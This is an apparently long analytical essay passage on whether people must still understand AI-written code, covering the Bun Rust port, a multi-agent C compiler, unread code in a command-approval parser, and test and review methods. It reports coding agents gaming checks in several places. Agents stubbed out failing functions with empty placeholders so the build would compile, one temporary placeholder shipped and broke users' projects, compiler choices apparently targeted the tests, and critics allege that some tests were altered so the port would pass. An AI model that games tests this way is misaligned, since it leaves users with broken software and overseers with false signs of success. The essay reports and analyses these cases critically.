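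Judging a design change requires knowing what else it will affect. Ayende reviews code for a project that is more than fifteen years old and has over a million lines. In a single week, the changes he reviewed ranged from a few hundred lines to more than 10,000, and for each he had to consider how the new code would interact with the rest. He also cites Hyrum's law, which holds that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on every behavior they can observe, whether or not it is documented. If the billing program has always sorted the bills by street, the firm that delivers them may have planned its routes around that order, even if the documentation doesn't guarantee it. An agent that changed the order could then disrupt the deliveries.

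An AI maintainer needs good records as well as ability, so more intelligence would help less here than one might expect. The billing program's code doesn't show how the delivery firm plans its routes, so even a superintelligence that saw only the code wouldn't know, though it might think to ask. Ayende makes a similar point about rewriting code from scratch, which Mortimer recommends. The old code has survived real use and reflects days or weeks of somebody telling the agent what to adjust. An agent that rewrites it throws that history away, and people have to check the new version again.

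Somebody also has to know when to stop, either because the work is finished or because it has gone wrong. *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, an essay on Martin Fowler's website, describes the scarce skill as knowing when something that works is "actually safe to trust in production". A mediocre agent could avoid most disasters by stopping whenever it was unsure and calling a person, but that person would have to understand the software well enough to take over. To replace that person, the agent would have to usually be right when it was sure, and have a safe fallback when it was unsure, such as restoring yesterday's version.

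Accountability for the result is different, because people decide who can be held accountable. Ewerlöf's point that nobody can fine an AI system would hold however capable the system became.

The first four jobs take no more ability than competent people in the relevant trades have. Step 3 only requires a system to match people, whereas a superintelligence would far exceed the best of them at nearly everything. A defender of step 4 could reply that the system might still count as superintelligent, because no person can match the engineer, the billing manager and the lawyer all at once, or work around the clock as thousands of copies. But the water company only needs a system that is good at programming, billing and a little contract law, not one that can also prove theorems and design vaccines.

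### Paying one credit card with another

Another defence of step 4 is that a system that only matched human ability would eventually get stuck, and nobody would then be able to help. Steve Krouse made the best-known version of this point in *Vibe code is legacy code* (2025). He observes that programmers already call code that nobody understands "legacy code", and that they hate working on it. He compares a non-programmer who vibe codes a large project, and intends to maintain it, to a child with a credit card who has never heard of debt. The child can buy anything in the shop at first, but the bill arrives a month later. Someone who doesn't understand the code can then only ask the AI to fix it, which is "like paying off credit card debt with another credit card".

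Krouse is happy to vibe code apps that he doesn't need to develop further, such as the ones he made to calculate weekly growth rates and to propose to his fiancée, because their technical debt doesn't matter. For a large project, he warns that starting again with a well-written program can be easier than repairing one that nobody understands.

The comparison is apt, but it proves less than it seems to. Paying one card with another makes sense if the second charges less interest, and a newer model that understands the old code better is like a card with a lower rate. Relying on newer models is ruinous, though, if each repair adds more trouble than it removes, as the fix that Lattner described would have done. And even a borrower who has moved her debt successfully for years is in trouble when no bank will give her another card. The equivalent for software is an unrepaired failure, a fault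 that the AI system maintaining the software can neither prevent nor fix. So it matters a great deal how often such failures happen and how much damage they do.

Two calculations with invented numbers illustrate this. Both treat changes to the software as independent, meaning that the outcome of one change doesn't affect the next.

Suppose each change an AI agent makes to a company's software has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure that the agent can't fix. Even at that low rate, the chance that 1,000 changes cause no such failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the company would probably have at least one. If the chance per change is 0.01%, the chance of avoiding such a failure rises to about 90%. But if the company makes 1,000 changes a year, that chance falls to about 37% over ten years.

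Suppose that an unrepaired failure costs $5 million if nobody understands the system and $0.5 million if somebody does. If the company makes 1,000 changes a year and each has a 0.01% chance of causing such a failure, it should expect 0.1 failures a year. The average annual cost is then $500,000 without understanding and $50,000 with it, so the understanding is worth about $450,000 a year. That would pay for an engineer or two whose job was to know the system. If the agent became ten times as reliable, the understanding would be worth only $45,000 a year, and the company might reasonably do without it.

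The stakes matter just as much. Suppose somebody writes a tool to log her own runs and changes it 100 times a year. If each change had a 1% chance of ruining the tool for good, she would lose it about once a year and could have an agent write another. For a payment system, the same failure might cost $500 million if nobody understood the code and $50 million if somebody did. The chance per change would then have to fall to one in a million before understanding was worth as little as $450,000 a year. Willison makes a similar distinction, without figures, when he calls it "grossly irresponsible" to vibe code software for other people.

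So the level of capability that makes understanding unnecessary depends on the software. In these examples, the tolerable chance of failure varies by a factor of 10,000. Compilers are extremely reliable at a hard task and have no general intelligence, which counts against a defense of step 4 that someone might offer, that only a superintelligence could keep failures to one in a million changes. Being reliable at ordinary work is different from being able to do extraordinary work, and AI may improve at one much faster than at the other.

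The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a related distinction in his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks may succeed on the same 70% every time, or it may have a 30% chance of failing on any given task. A company can use the first agent if it assigns only the tasks the agent does reliably. He calls the second "pretty useless" for automation, although both get the same score on most benchmarks. He thinks that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without a person. By that rule, the payment company can't leave its agent to run on its own, though the runner can.

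The assumption that changes are independent is also doubtful. A patch in the wrong place can make every later change riskier, so a good first year would be a poor guide to the fifth. Or one mistaken belief, such as that weekends count, could cause a dozen failures at once. At the same average rate, such clusters would leave more years without any failure and make the bad years worse. A company that could survive one $5 million failure might not survive three in the same month, so understanding would be worth more to it than the average loss it would prevent.

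### Software that people already run without understanding it

Human teams don't meet the standard that the argument seems to demand of AI. The engineer Charity Majors, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, describes domains "where nobody has full context" as a normal part of working life. Ayende gives two examples of software that had become almost impossible to change safely. One is the core systems of many banks, written in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. The other is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, as it stood at the time of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read data from servers' memory. He offers both as warnings, but the banks kept operating. If people can run banks on programs they only partly understand, it is hard to see why an AI system would have to be superintelligent to do as well.

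One can object that banks cope with old COBOL largely by leaving it alone. A system that people rarely change has few chances to fail in new ways, whereas a company with coding agents may make thousands of changes a year. When something does break, bank staff can also read the relevant part of the program, find a retired colleague's notes and learn enough to repair it. This objection is fair, but meeting it would take only an automated coder that can learn an unfamiliar program under pressure and change it without breaking it, rather than a superintelligence.

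Easy checks further reduce how reliable an agent needs to be. If an agent makes a ruinous change once in every thousand, and tests catch nine in ten of those before deployment, ruinous changes get through 0.01% of the time, the same rate as for an untested agent ten times as reliable. Ayende thinks that having one agent review another only moves the problem up a layer, because somebody still has to state unambiguously what the system should do. He is right about mistakes like the one with working days, but a reviewer doesn't need a very precise specification to notice that a change has tripled everyone's water bill.

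Step 4 is therefore probably false for most software, but rejecting it makes programmers' continuing need to understand code stronger evidence against ambitious claims about AI. If removing that need would take a superintelligence, the fact that it remains shows only that superintelligence hasn't arrived, which hardly anyone disputes. If a reliable automated coder would be enough, the same fact suggests that companies don't have one yet, or at least not one reliable enough for their most important systems.

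### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor come close to arguing that people would have to understand software however capable AI became. Their essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026), published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding means framing the problem and specifying what to build, and executing means designing and writing the software. Delivering includes testing it, fitting it into other systems, maintaining it and being accountable for it. They think AI has already removed most of the work from executing, but hasn't done the same for deciding and delivering, for reasons other than "capability limitations".

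In their account, engineers need a deep understanding of the codebase, the business and its environment to do any of this well. Narayanan said in his keynote that delivering includes "understanding your code deeply enough to be accountable for what you release". In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani similarly has agents plan, build and test while engineers keep the authority to decide, approve and own.

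The main evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, which found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that each layer is roughly a third of the work. If agents did the middle layer instantly, a team could deliver at most 50% more in the same time, so 30% is about what we would expect.

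But we would expect much the same if engineers were spending their days checking unreliable code, and in that case better agents would remove the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to conceding this. They write that today's AI is so unreliable that teams which shipped critical code without fully testing and understanding it would risk their own existence. Narayanan can say this consistently because he measures reliability separately from capability. But reliability is still a property of the AI, and developers are trying to improve it. He reports that it rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years in which capability rose sharply, which is a reason to expect slow progress rather than none.

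Their argument about deciding is more interesting. They accept that companies will hand over more decisions as AI improves. But once every company can delegate a decision, making it well gives none of them an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. Since software keeps getting more complex, they see no end to this process. They also cite Fred Brooks, who argued forty years ago in *No Silver Bullet* that part of the difficulty of software is essential, because it is hard to specify what a program should do, and that better tools remove only the rest.

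This may well explain why software engineers will keep their jobs, which is the essay's question, but it doesn't show that anyone must understand the decisions they have handed over to AI. If the water company's agent reliably used a median when it should, the company's engineers could stop thinking about medians and spend their time on whether to offer leak insurance. They would need to understand what customers want and what the software is for, but they might not need to know how it works.

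Accountability is a better reason to expect a lasting need, because it doesn't rest on a prediction about what AI will be unable to do. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even if the technical barriers disappear, people can choose through norms, laws and policy to keep humans accountable. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. A law could require somebody to understand a hospital's software even if a superintelligence had written it. The premise missing from step 5 would then be false, and people would need to understand code because of the law rather than any limit of the AI.

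Some commentators doubt that companies will keep paying people to stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that viral accounts of unsupervised agents deleting databases are "man bites dog" stories, newsworthy because such carelessness is rare. That isn't very reassuring, since unread code makes the news only when it fails spectacularly, and several people at the leading AI companies have said that they hardly read code any more. The engineer whose post Vembu was answering wrote that "nobody knows anything" at a large company where management wanted the team to ship as much as it could, so the lack of understanding there is weak evidence of how good the team's coding agent was. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps.

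Mounk asked Narayanan whether the sandwich only reflects the present stage of the technology. Mounk suggested that within three to ten years, companies might have agents that judge which problems are worth solving and test code against the company's needs. New firms built around AI might also not need a human to blame. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with his critics. In his keynote he said that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems behaved well, and that people should use policy and politics to prevent it. That is a reason to stop such firms from taking over, but it leaves open the possibility that they could exist.

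The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, has a more basic objection. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be so capable that calculations about what AI can't do will be irrelevant. If that happens, the AI unreliability that now keeps engineers busy could disappear quickly, and so could most of the reasons for a person to decide what to build. A legislature could still require somebody at the water company to understand the billing program. But the company would gain nothing from her understanding except compliance, and it would be tempted to give the job to somebody who approves the AI's work without understanding it.

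## How far present systems can build and maintain software that nobody reads

A company that wanted to stop understanding its software would need agents that can build a program, repair it when it fails, and keep changing it for years without degrading it. There is far more evidence about building than about repair or long-term change. Agents can build a large program in a week or two, but it takes years to find out whether a program stays easy to change.

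### Building large programs

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment that Carlini ran at Anthropic in early 2026. He set 16 coding agents to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux operating system. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file about it, worked in its own copy of the project, and merged the result into a shared version. A script then started a new session, which usually took on the next obvious problem. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. Their compiler could build a working Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

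Carlini left the coding to the agents but specified some of the design in advance. He spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that kept them on course without him. He warns that these checks have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. He also says the compiler can't yet replace a real one. It failed on some projects, and it had to call GCC, an established C compiler, for one step in starting Linux on PCs. The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

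A few months later Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, tried something larger. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and includes tools for building and testing JavaScript software. It gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Its code sometimes released memory too early, twice or never, so Bun kept crashing or leaking memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes.

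Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The work would have cost an outside customer about $165,000. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and that in practice the team would never have done it by hand. Sumner isn't neutral, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a model it had not yet released.

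Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three files. Up to 64 agents then worked at once. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another applied their corrections. For most of the 11 days Sumner watched the agents' output, and when something went wrong he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

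He also read a lot of the new code next to the Zig original, but he couldn't have read all of it in 11 days. The port added about a million lines, which would take about 280 hours to read at a line a second, and 11 days is only 264 hours.

In both projects, correct behavior was already defined, so the agents could check their work against it. Carlini's agents had existing test suites and could compare their compiler with GCC. Sumner's had the Zig version and a test suite that makes over a million checks. Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating the port would require a test suite at least that robust, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. He quotes the engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks the model Sumner used works best on "hard, focused tasks with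 clear reward functions".

The water company has no second billing program that it knows to be correct. A faithful port of its current program would still charge fees on fees. Sumner's agents carried at least one old mistake over from Zig.

A less faithful rebuild can instead lose what the original's maintainers learned. In *The 'Million AI Monkeys' Hypothesis & Real-World Projects*, Ayende discusses how the internet company Cloudflare used AI to rebuild Next.js, a popular toolkit for websites, in a week. Within days, people had found several critical security flaws, including some that the makers of Next.js had already fixed in their own version. Cloudflare had called its version highly experimental, but several customers were already using it.

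### Finding and repairing faults

Carlini's agents were good at repairs as long as the tests gave each of them a different fault to work on. Compiling Linux was one huge task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, and each fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini had to work out a way to locate the faults before the agents could make progress again. The new testing program compiled most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve one of those files, and the agents could narrow the search further and make the repair.

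The agents that worked on Bun had clearer signals. When Sumner first tried to compile the translation, he got about 16,000 errors, each with a message giving its location, and the agents worked through them. Once the program ran, they turned to the failing tests, and within two days of the first full test run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. These repairs were impressive and would have taken people months, but in every case the compiler or a failing test had already shown that something was wrong.

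Some faults got past all of these checks. By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in Zig but broke in Rust, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program carried out a necessary step inside a check in the code. Zig runs such a step in every version of a program, but the agents chose a kind of Rust check that is left out of the version users get, so the step was left out too. The developers' own version still worked, but a feature that updates a web page during editing broke for some users. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have missed the fault, because spotting it requires knowing exactly how each line behaves in its language.

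Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Bun's tests had missed many bugs in the Zig code, so it makes no sense to trust them with a million lines that nobody has reviewed. He had fallen out with Bun's developers over the quality of their code, though he admits he hadn't thought the technology could complete the port. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that other critics say the developers altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the developers skipped or deleted none, which doesn't rule out altering some.

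Kelley is right that the tests can't show that the new code is correct. But Bun's users had to choose between the Rust port and the old Zig version, which also had bugs, and the evidence favours the port. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixes. However, that is his own count, and the 19 new faults include only those found before the general release.

Prisma, which runs a cloud service on Bun, provides some outside evidence. It describes a test that ran the same script on both versions to look for a memory leak. On the last Zig release, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds. On the Rust version, it never went much above 118 MiB in 4,096 rounds. Prisma also found that its database connections, which used to lock up when the service resumed after a pause, recovered on the Rust version.

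Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code in July and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't out yet, which supports the first claim.

Bun's team has since automated more of the repair work. A program generates unusual inputs for Bun around the clock and sends any failures to Claude, which reproduces each one and proposes a fix. By July, Claude had proposed about 15 fixes this way, and people still reviewed each one.

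### Keeping a program easy to change

The C compiler became harder to improve as it grew. Towards the end of the project, the agents frequently broke working features when they added new ones or fixed bugs. Carlini responded with stricter tests that blocked such changes. He had also assigned one agent to merge duplicated code and another to criticise the design. Even so, he tried hard to remove several remaining limitations and didn't fully succeed. On Naur's account, we would expect something like this if the agents were patching the code without understanding its design, but a C compiler is also hard to write.

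Chris Lattner reviewed the compiler's published history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He was impressed by its coherent design, which followed standard practice, and by the good documentation of its major parts. He compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several choices seemed designed to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite, and thought that its bug reports confirmed this. He also saw nothing new in it, and suspected that the model had in effect translated large parts of existing compilers.

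If he is right, the good overall structure is weaker evidence of the agents' ability than it seems, because compiler writers settled on that structure decades ago and described it in textbooks. Agents writing the water company's billing program would have no such textbook to draw on.

Ayende thinks the compiler's faults are architectural and that turning it into a production compiler would take about as much work as writing one directly, and nobody seems to have tried. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) noticed in July that the compiler had received no changes for months, and neither had a web browser that the company Cursor built with AI. The programs may have been too hard to maintain, or they may have been demonstrations that had served their purpose.

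Bun is a better test, because people depend on it and its developers have kept changing it. Sumner protected the team's understanding of the design by having the agents write Rust that followed the Zig code as closely as possible. He says that anyone who understood the old code can understand the new code. Almost all of the program's text changed, but the people who knew the reasons for its design stayed in charge, as if group A in Naur's example had never left.

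The port took 11 days, but progress afterward was slower. Sumner merged the new code in May and announced a release for July 7, but it came out on August 20. On July 27, Lockwood found that the project had gone 11 weeks without a release, the longest gap since at least 2022. The number of open proposals from its automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, and he calculated that testing them one at a time would take 86 days. He also saw Anthropic staff becoming more involved, and guessed that the real cost was approaching $800,000. That estimate is rough, since it assumes that the company had spent $10,000 a day since the start, but the $165,000 figure covers only the work up to the merge.

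In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a developer who had moved all his work to Bun, found more than 5,000 open pull requests (PRs) shortly before the release. In a month, the automated account had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790. Piirainen also quotes Sumner's remark that "most of Bun’s PRs come from Claude prompting Claude". The backlog suggests that agents were proposing changes faster than anyone, human or AI, could decide which belonged in Bun, although it isn't itself a fault in the program.

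The releases since then count against the gloomier predictions. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 2,900 fixed issues and reports that Bun passes 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older program it is meant to replace, though some of that work may predate the port. The notes for Bun 1.4.1, which followed in September, list 202 more fixes and support for HTTP/2, a newer way for browsers and servers to communicate. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced another 166 fixes on October 10, and a tool that checks programs written in TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript. The tool is also a port of an existing one, and it passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

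So five months after the port, the developers could still add substantial features. The count of fixes doesn't show how many of the fixed issues were faults that agents had introduced, or how many of the changes a person had read. Five months is also short compared with the roughly ten years that the compiler in Naur's example took to decay.

### Leaving production code unread

In February 2026 the software company StrongDM published a rule against human code review. Such a rule shows how much risk a company will accept, but not how well the resulting software works.

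In *Software 2.0*, Aaron Stannard describes having AI agents write ShellSyntaxTree, a program whose code he rarely reviews. Netclaw, an AI assistant that he develops, relies on it. Netclaw has thousands of active installations and can run commands on its user's computer. It asks the user to approve a command unless the command fits a pattern she has already approved, and ShellSyntaxTree breaks each command into its parts so that Netclaw can recognise the pattern. If ShellSyntaxTree makes a mistake, Netclaw may run something that the user never agreed to. The agents writing ShellSyntaxTree at one point ran unattended for about two and a half days. Stannard says that he doesn't know the two command languages it handles well enough to write such a program himself, and has no interest in learning them.

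He gives three reasons why this works. The program has a narrow job, since it only has to describe a command's structure, not judge whether the command is safe. It is quick to check, because he collected thousands of commands from real use and can test the program on all of them in under a minute. He also develops Netclaw, so he soon learns of any mistakes and adds them to the collection.

He himself writes specifications, collects examples, and checks whether other programmers could use the result and whether Netclaw asks for approvals it shouldn't need. This work mostly involves understanding the software's purpose and behaviour. He insists that the vast majority of projects don't meet his conditions, and that people should read most of the code that AI writes.

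Stannard's case is the clearest example of code that stays unread in a place where mistakes matter. He reports that new versions sometimes get worse, but doesn't say how often. Users would also notice too much caution more easily than too much leniency. An overly cautious program shows them needless requests, but an overly lenient one lets Netclaw run commands without asking, and they may never find out. An attacker would also look for unusual commands, which Stannard's collection is least likely to contain.

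For most other software, the obstacle is that agents are unreliable on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR reports horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because models fail more often on longer tasks, and it is more relevant to someone who doesn't intend to read the code.

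Suppose a project consists of five tasks and fails if any one of them fails. If the outcomes are independent, an agent that completes each task half the time will finish about 3% of such projects. At 80% it will finish about a third, and it needs 99% to finish 95%. Somebody or something therefore has to check the agent's work, even on tasks within a long 80% horizon. In practice, most of these failures don't ruin a project, because an agent can often try again if it finds out that it has failed.

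Passing tests isn't enough to show that an agent has succeeded. METR found that software maintainers would reject many of the agent-written changes that pass their projects' tests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. A success rate that includes those tasks measures what people and agents achieve together, and the people who intervened almost certainly needed to know something about the work.

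### Jobs that agents have taken over, and jobs nobody has tested

The port of Bun shows that agents can work without a human who understands most of the code line by line, if they have a working program to copy, extensive tests, and a supervisor who knows the design. Stannard's experience extends this to new programs that are narrow and easy to check. It is harder to say how much of the remaining human work agents could take over, because a person was still doing it in each of these cases.

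Present systems have rarely had to notice that a request was wrong. Carlini's agents had no reason to check whether anyone needed another C compiler, and Sumner's agents would have done harm by changing Bun's purpose. No existing program or test suite would have exposed the water company's mistake about working days.

Agents have diagnosed thousands of failures that came with an error message or a failing test. These cases don't include a live system failing in a way that no test reproduces, when nobody available knows how its parts fit together.

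The evidence from the C compiler about design changes is discouraging, but it is old by the standards of the field, and Sumner used a newer model. His port doesn't show whether that model handles design changes better, because he told the agents to leave the design alone. Later releases added features that needed some design decisions, and a team that had known Bun for years was there to make them.

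The agents were worst at judging when their work was finished. When Sumner asked them to get the program to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to defend, and the problem went away within hours. But at least one placeholder survived, a table size that an agent had set to 64 instead of the original 2,048 and marked as temporary. The smaller table cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some users' projects hit the limit.

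Carlini also warns that when the tests pass, it is easy to assume that the job is done, "when this is rarely the case". He used to break into companies' products to find their weaknesses, and he worries about programmers deploying software that they have never personally verified.

People also remained responsible for the result. Sumner tried out the new Bun himself before merging it, then waited three months to release it because he wasn't yet confident enough. Stannard decides what counts as good enough for Netclaw.

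An experiment to test most of these jobs together would be easy to design but slow to run. A company would take a large program that people use every day, remove everyone who knows how it works, and have agents maintain it for several years while customers, laws and neighbouring systems changed. The company would count the failures that the agents couldn't repair. Bun would come close to this experiment if Sumner and his team left. The water company's billing program would be a harder test, because nobody could check it against an existing version that was correct.

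## Checking software without reading it

The FORTRAN compiler of 1957 produced machine code that programmers would otherwise have written by hand. They couldn't go on checking every instruction, so over the next half century computer scientists found other reasons to trust compilers. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, list the main steps:

- In 1967 John McCarthy and James Painter published a proof that a compiler for arithmetic expressions was correct.
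- In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards published a conformance suite for FORTRAN, a set of test programs that anyone could run through a compiler to see whether it followed the language standard.
- In 1998 Amir Pnueli and colleagues described translation validation, in which a separate tool checks, after each compilation, that the result does the same as the original program. The compiler can have bugs as long as the tool notices whenever they matter.
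- In 2009 Xavier Leroy described a realistic compiler with a machine-checked proof of its correctness.
- In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues looked for bugs in C compilers by generating random programs, compiling each with several compilers and investigating any disagreement.

None of these methods requires anyone to read the machine code of each program. Ferris and Bonilla think the precedent is useful but limited, because coding agents have to guess what people want and may modify their own tests. Evidence about a compiler also applies to every program it compiles, whereas evidence about the water company's billing program applies only to that program and may no longer hold once an agent changes it. Checks on agent-written code therefore have to be practical to repeat after every change, as translation validation repeats its check after every compilation.

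Anthropic already repeats many checks in this way. Willison quotes Boris Cherny, who said in September 2026 that production code written by Claude should meet a higher bar than code written by humans. Cherny lists automatic rules about style and common mistakes, many tests, automated reviews of code and security, and daily fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program random or malformed inputs to make it fail. All such checks still depend on somebody understanding something about the software.

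### Tests and where the right answers come from

A test needs an input and a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether the program's output is right. The person who writes the test can ignore how the program works but has to know what the program should do.

Testers often lack a good oracle, meaning a reliable way to know what a program's output should be. Researchers call this the test-oracle problem. A tester can easily work out the late fee on $1,000 that is ten days overdue, but would find it much harder to say what a program should forecast for next summer's water demand, because people use such a program when they don't already know the answer.

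An agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both, such as counting weekends in a grace period. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that tests written by the same AI as the code are no longer independent evidence, and that users now have to check whether the tests capture what they meant. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which test suites written by language models concentrated on the kinds of errors that models make and neglected those that people make.

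Having different people write the test and the code helps. When Willison and Alex Garcia fixed security flaws in Datasette, Willison's tool for publishing data, one of them usually wrote a test that exposed the flaw and the other wrote the fix. A company could split the work between two agents like this, though two copies of the same model may misread a contract in the same way.

Even a test that expects the right answer may be too weak to catch much. Mutation testing measures this by planting small faults in copies of the program, one fault per copy, and running the tests on each. Suppose the late-fee function has only two tests. A customer who owes $1,000 should pay no fee after three days and $20 after ten. A tool might plant these five faults:

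| Planted fault | What the two tests show |
|---|---|
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Caught, because the fee after three days is $1 |
| `0.02` becomes `0.03` | Caught, because the fee after ten days is $25 |
| `min` becomes `max` | Caught, because the fee after ten days is $25 |
| `<=` becomes `<` | Missed |
| `25` becomes `30` | Missed |

The tests catch three faults out of five, a mutation score of 60%. Two more tests would catch the remaining faults. One checks that a customer pays nothing after exactly five days, and the other checks that a customer who owes $2,000 pays only $25 after ten days.

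Somebody still has to look at the faults that the tests miss, because some are harmless. Changing `<= 5` to `< 6` makes no difference if the program counts whole days. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes careful tests for 224 programming problems, which reached an average mutation score of 86.1%, and reports that some of the remaining faults had no observable effect.

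Mutation testing treats the current program as correct, so a perfect score means only that the tests would detect small changes to what the program does now. The billing program could get a perfect score and still wrongly count weekends.

Weak tests are common even where researchers have prepared them carefully. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, with tests that people screened for fairness. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined 14,446 solutions that had passed these tests, produced by 39 agents, and found that 18.6% failed a later, stricter set.

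But the stricter tests may demand more than the original problem descriptions do, because their makers derived them from the official repairs. Shen and colleagues had an AI model check 52 failed solutions against those descriptions. It judged that the description required the tested behaviour in 6 cases and didn't in 32, and it found the other 14 unclear. No person has repeated the check, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, the stricter tests evidently didn't establish which solutions were wrong.

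### Comparing one program with another

If a trusted program already does the same job, it can serve as the oracle. In differential testing, a tool runs the new program and the trusted one on the same inputs, perhaps millions of them, and lists the cases where their outputs differ. People only have to judge those cases. Carlini's compiler and Sumner's port of Bun both had a trusted program to compare against, but most new software doesn't.

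A company could have several agents write the same program independently and compare the results. It could also keep all the versions running and use the output that the majority produce, a technique called N-version programming. This works very well if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether this happens, using programs written by 27 students, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict.

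Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They made 69 attempts, using 23 models, five coding agents and three programming languages, and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests. They then ran these on a million random inputs and compared every output with a reference program's. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed. The worst failed 10,469 times, or on about 1% of inputs, and a program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

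At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake in geometry, even though they were written in different languages by agents from different companies. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they worked out the circle that passes through all three. But when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

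Majority voting still helped. Across every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million, and the worst group failed 419 times instead of 10,469. Voting removed unusual mistakes but not those that many of the programs shared.

Nogueira and colleagues found a smaller benefit with 12 models, most of them small or fairly old. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain they would expect if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, they achieved only 24% of the expected gain. The programs were most likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Other ways of combining programs may work better than voting. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites a study in which a selection method that favoured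 diversity achieved up to 95% of the gain from perfect independence.

When versions of the program disagree, someone who knows what it is for has to decide which is right. Comparing the versions doesn't reveal an error if they all give the same wrong answer.

### AI reviewers, and the limit of adding more

An AI reviewer receives a proposed change, usually with the request that prompted it and access to the rest of the code. It returns comments and often a verdict. A person who relies on it can skip reading the change but needs to know what the reviewer examined and how often it is wrong.

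Shen and colleagues paid an average of 12 cents for each review by Claude Opus 5.5 at a high effort setting. They had three Claude models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All the changes had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to the corrected labels. At its best, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the right ones. If a sixth of all incoming changes are wrong, a reviewer with these error rates raises the share of accepted changes that are right from 83% to 91%.

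That is a modest improvement, but the test was hard on the reviewers because it included only changes that were counted as wrong and had already passed a set of tests. Some of those changes may have been correct. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviewers, so they had no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

AI reviewers have done poorly on other tests too. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 174 known defects in open-source projects, showing them the change that had originally introduced each one. The best systems found about a third of all the defects and nearly half of the severe ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful, so a team that judged it by its comments would have badly overrated it.

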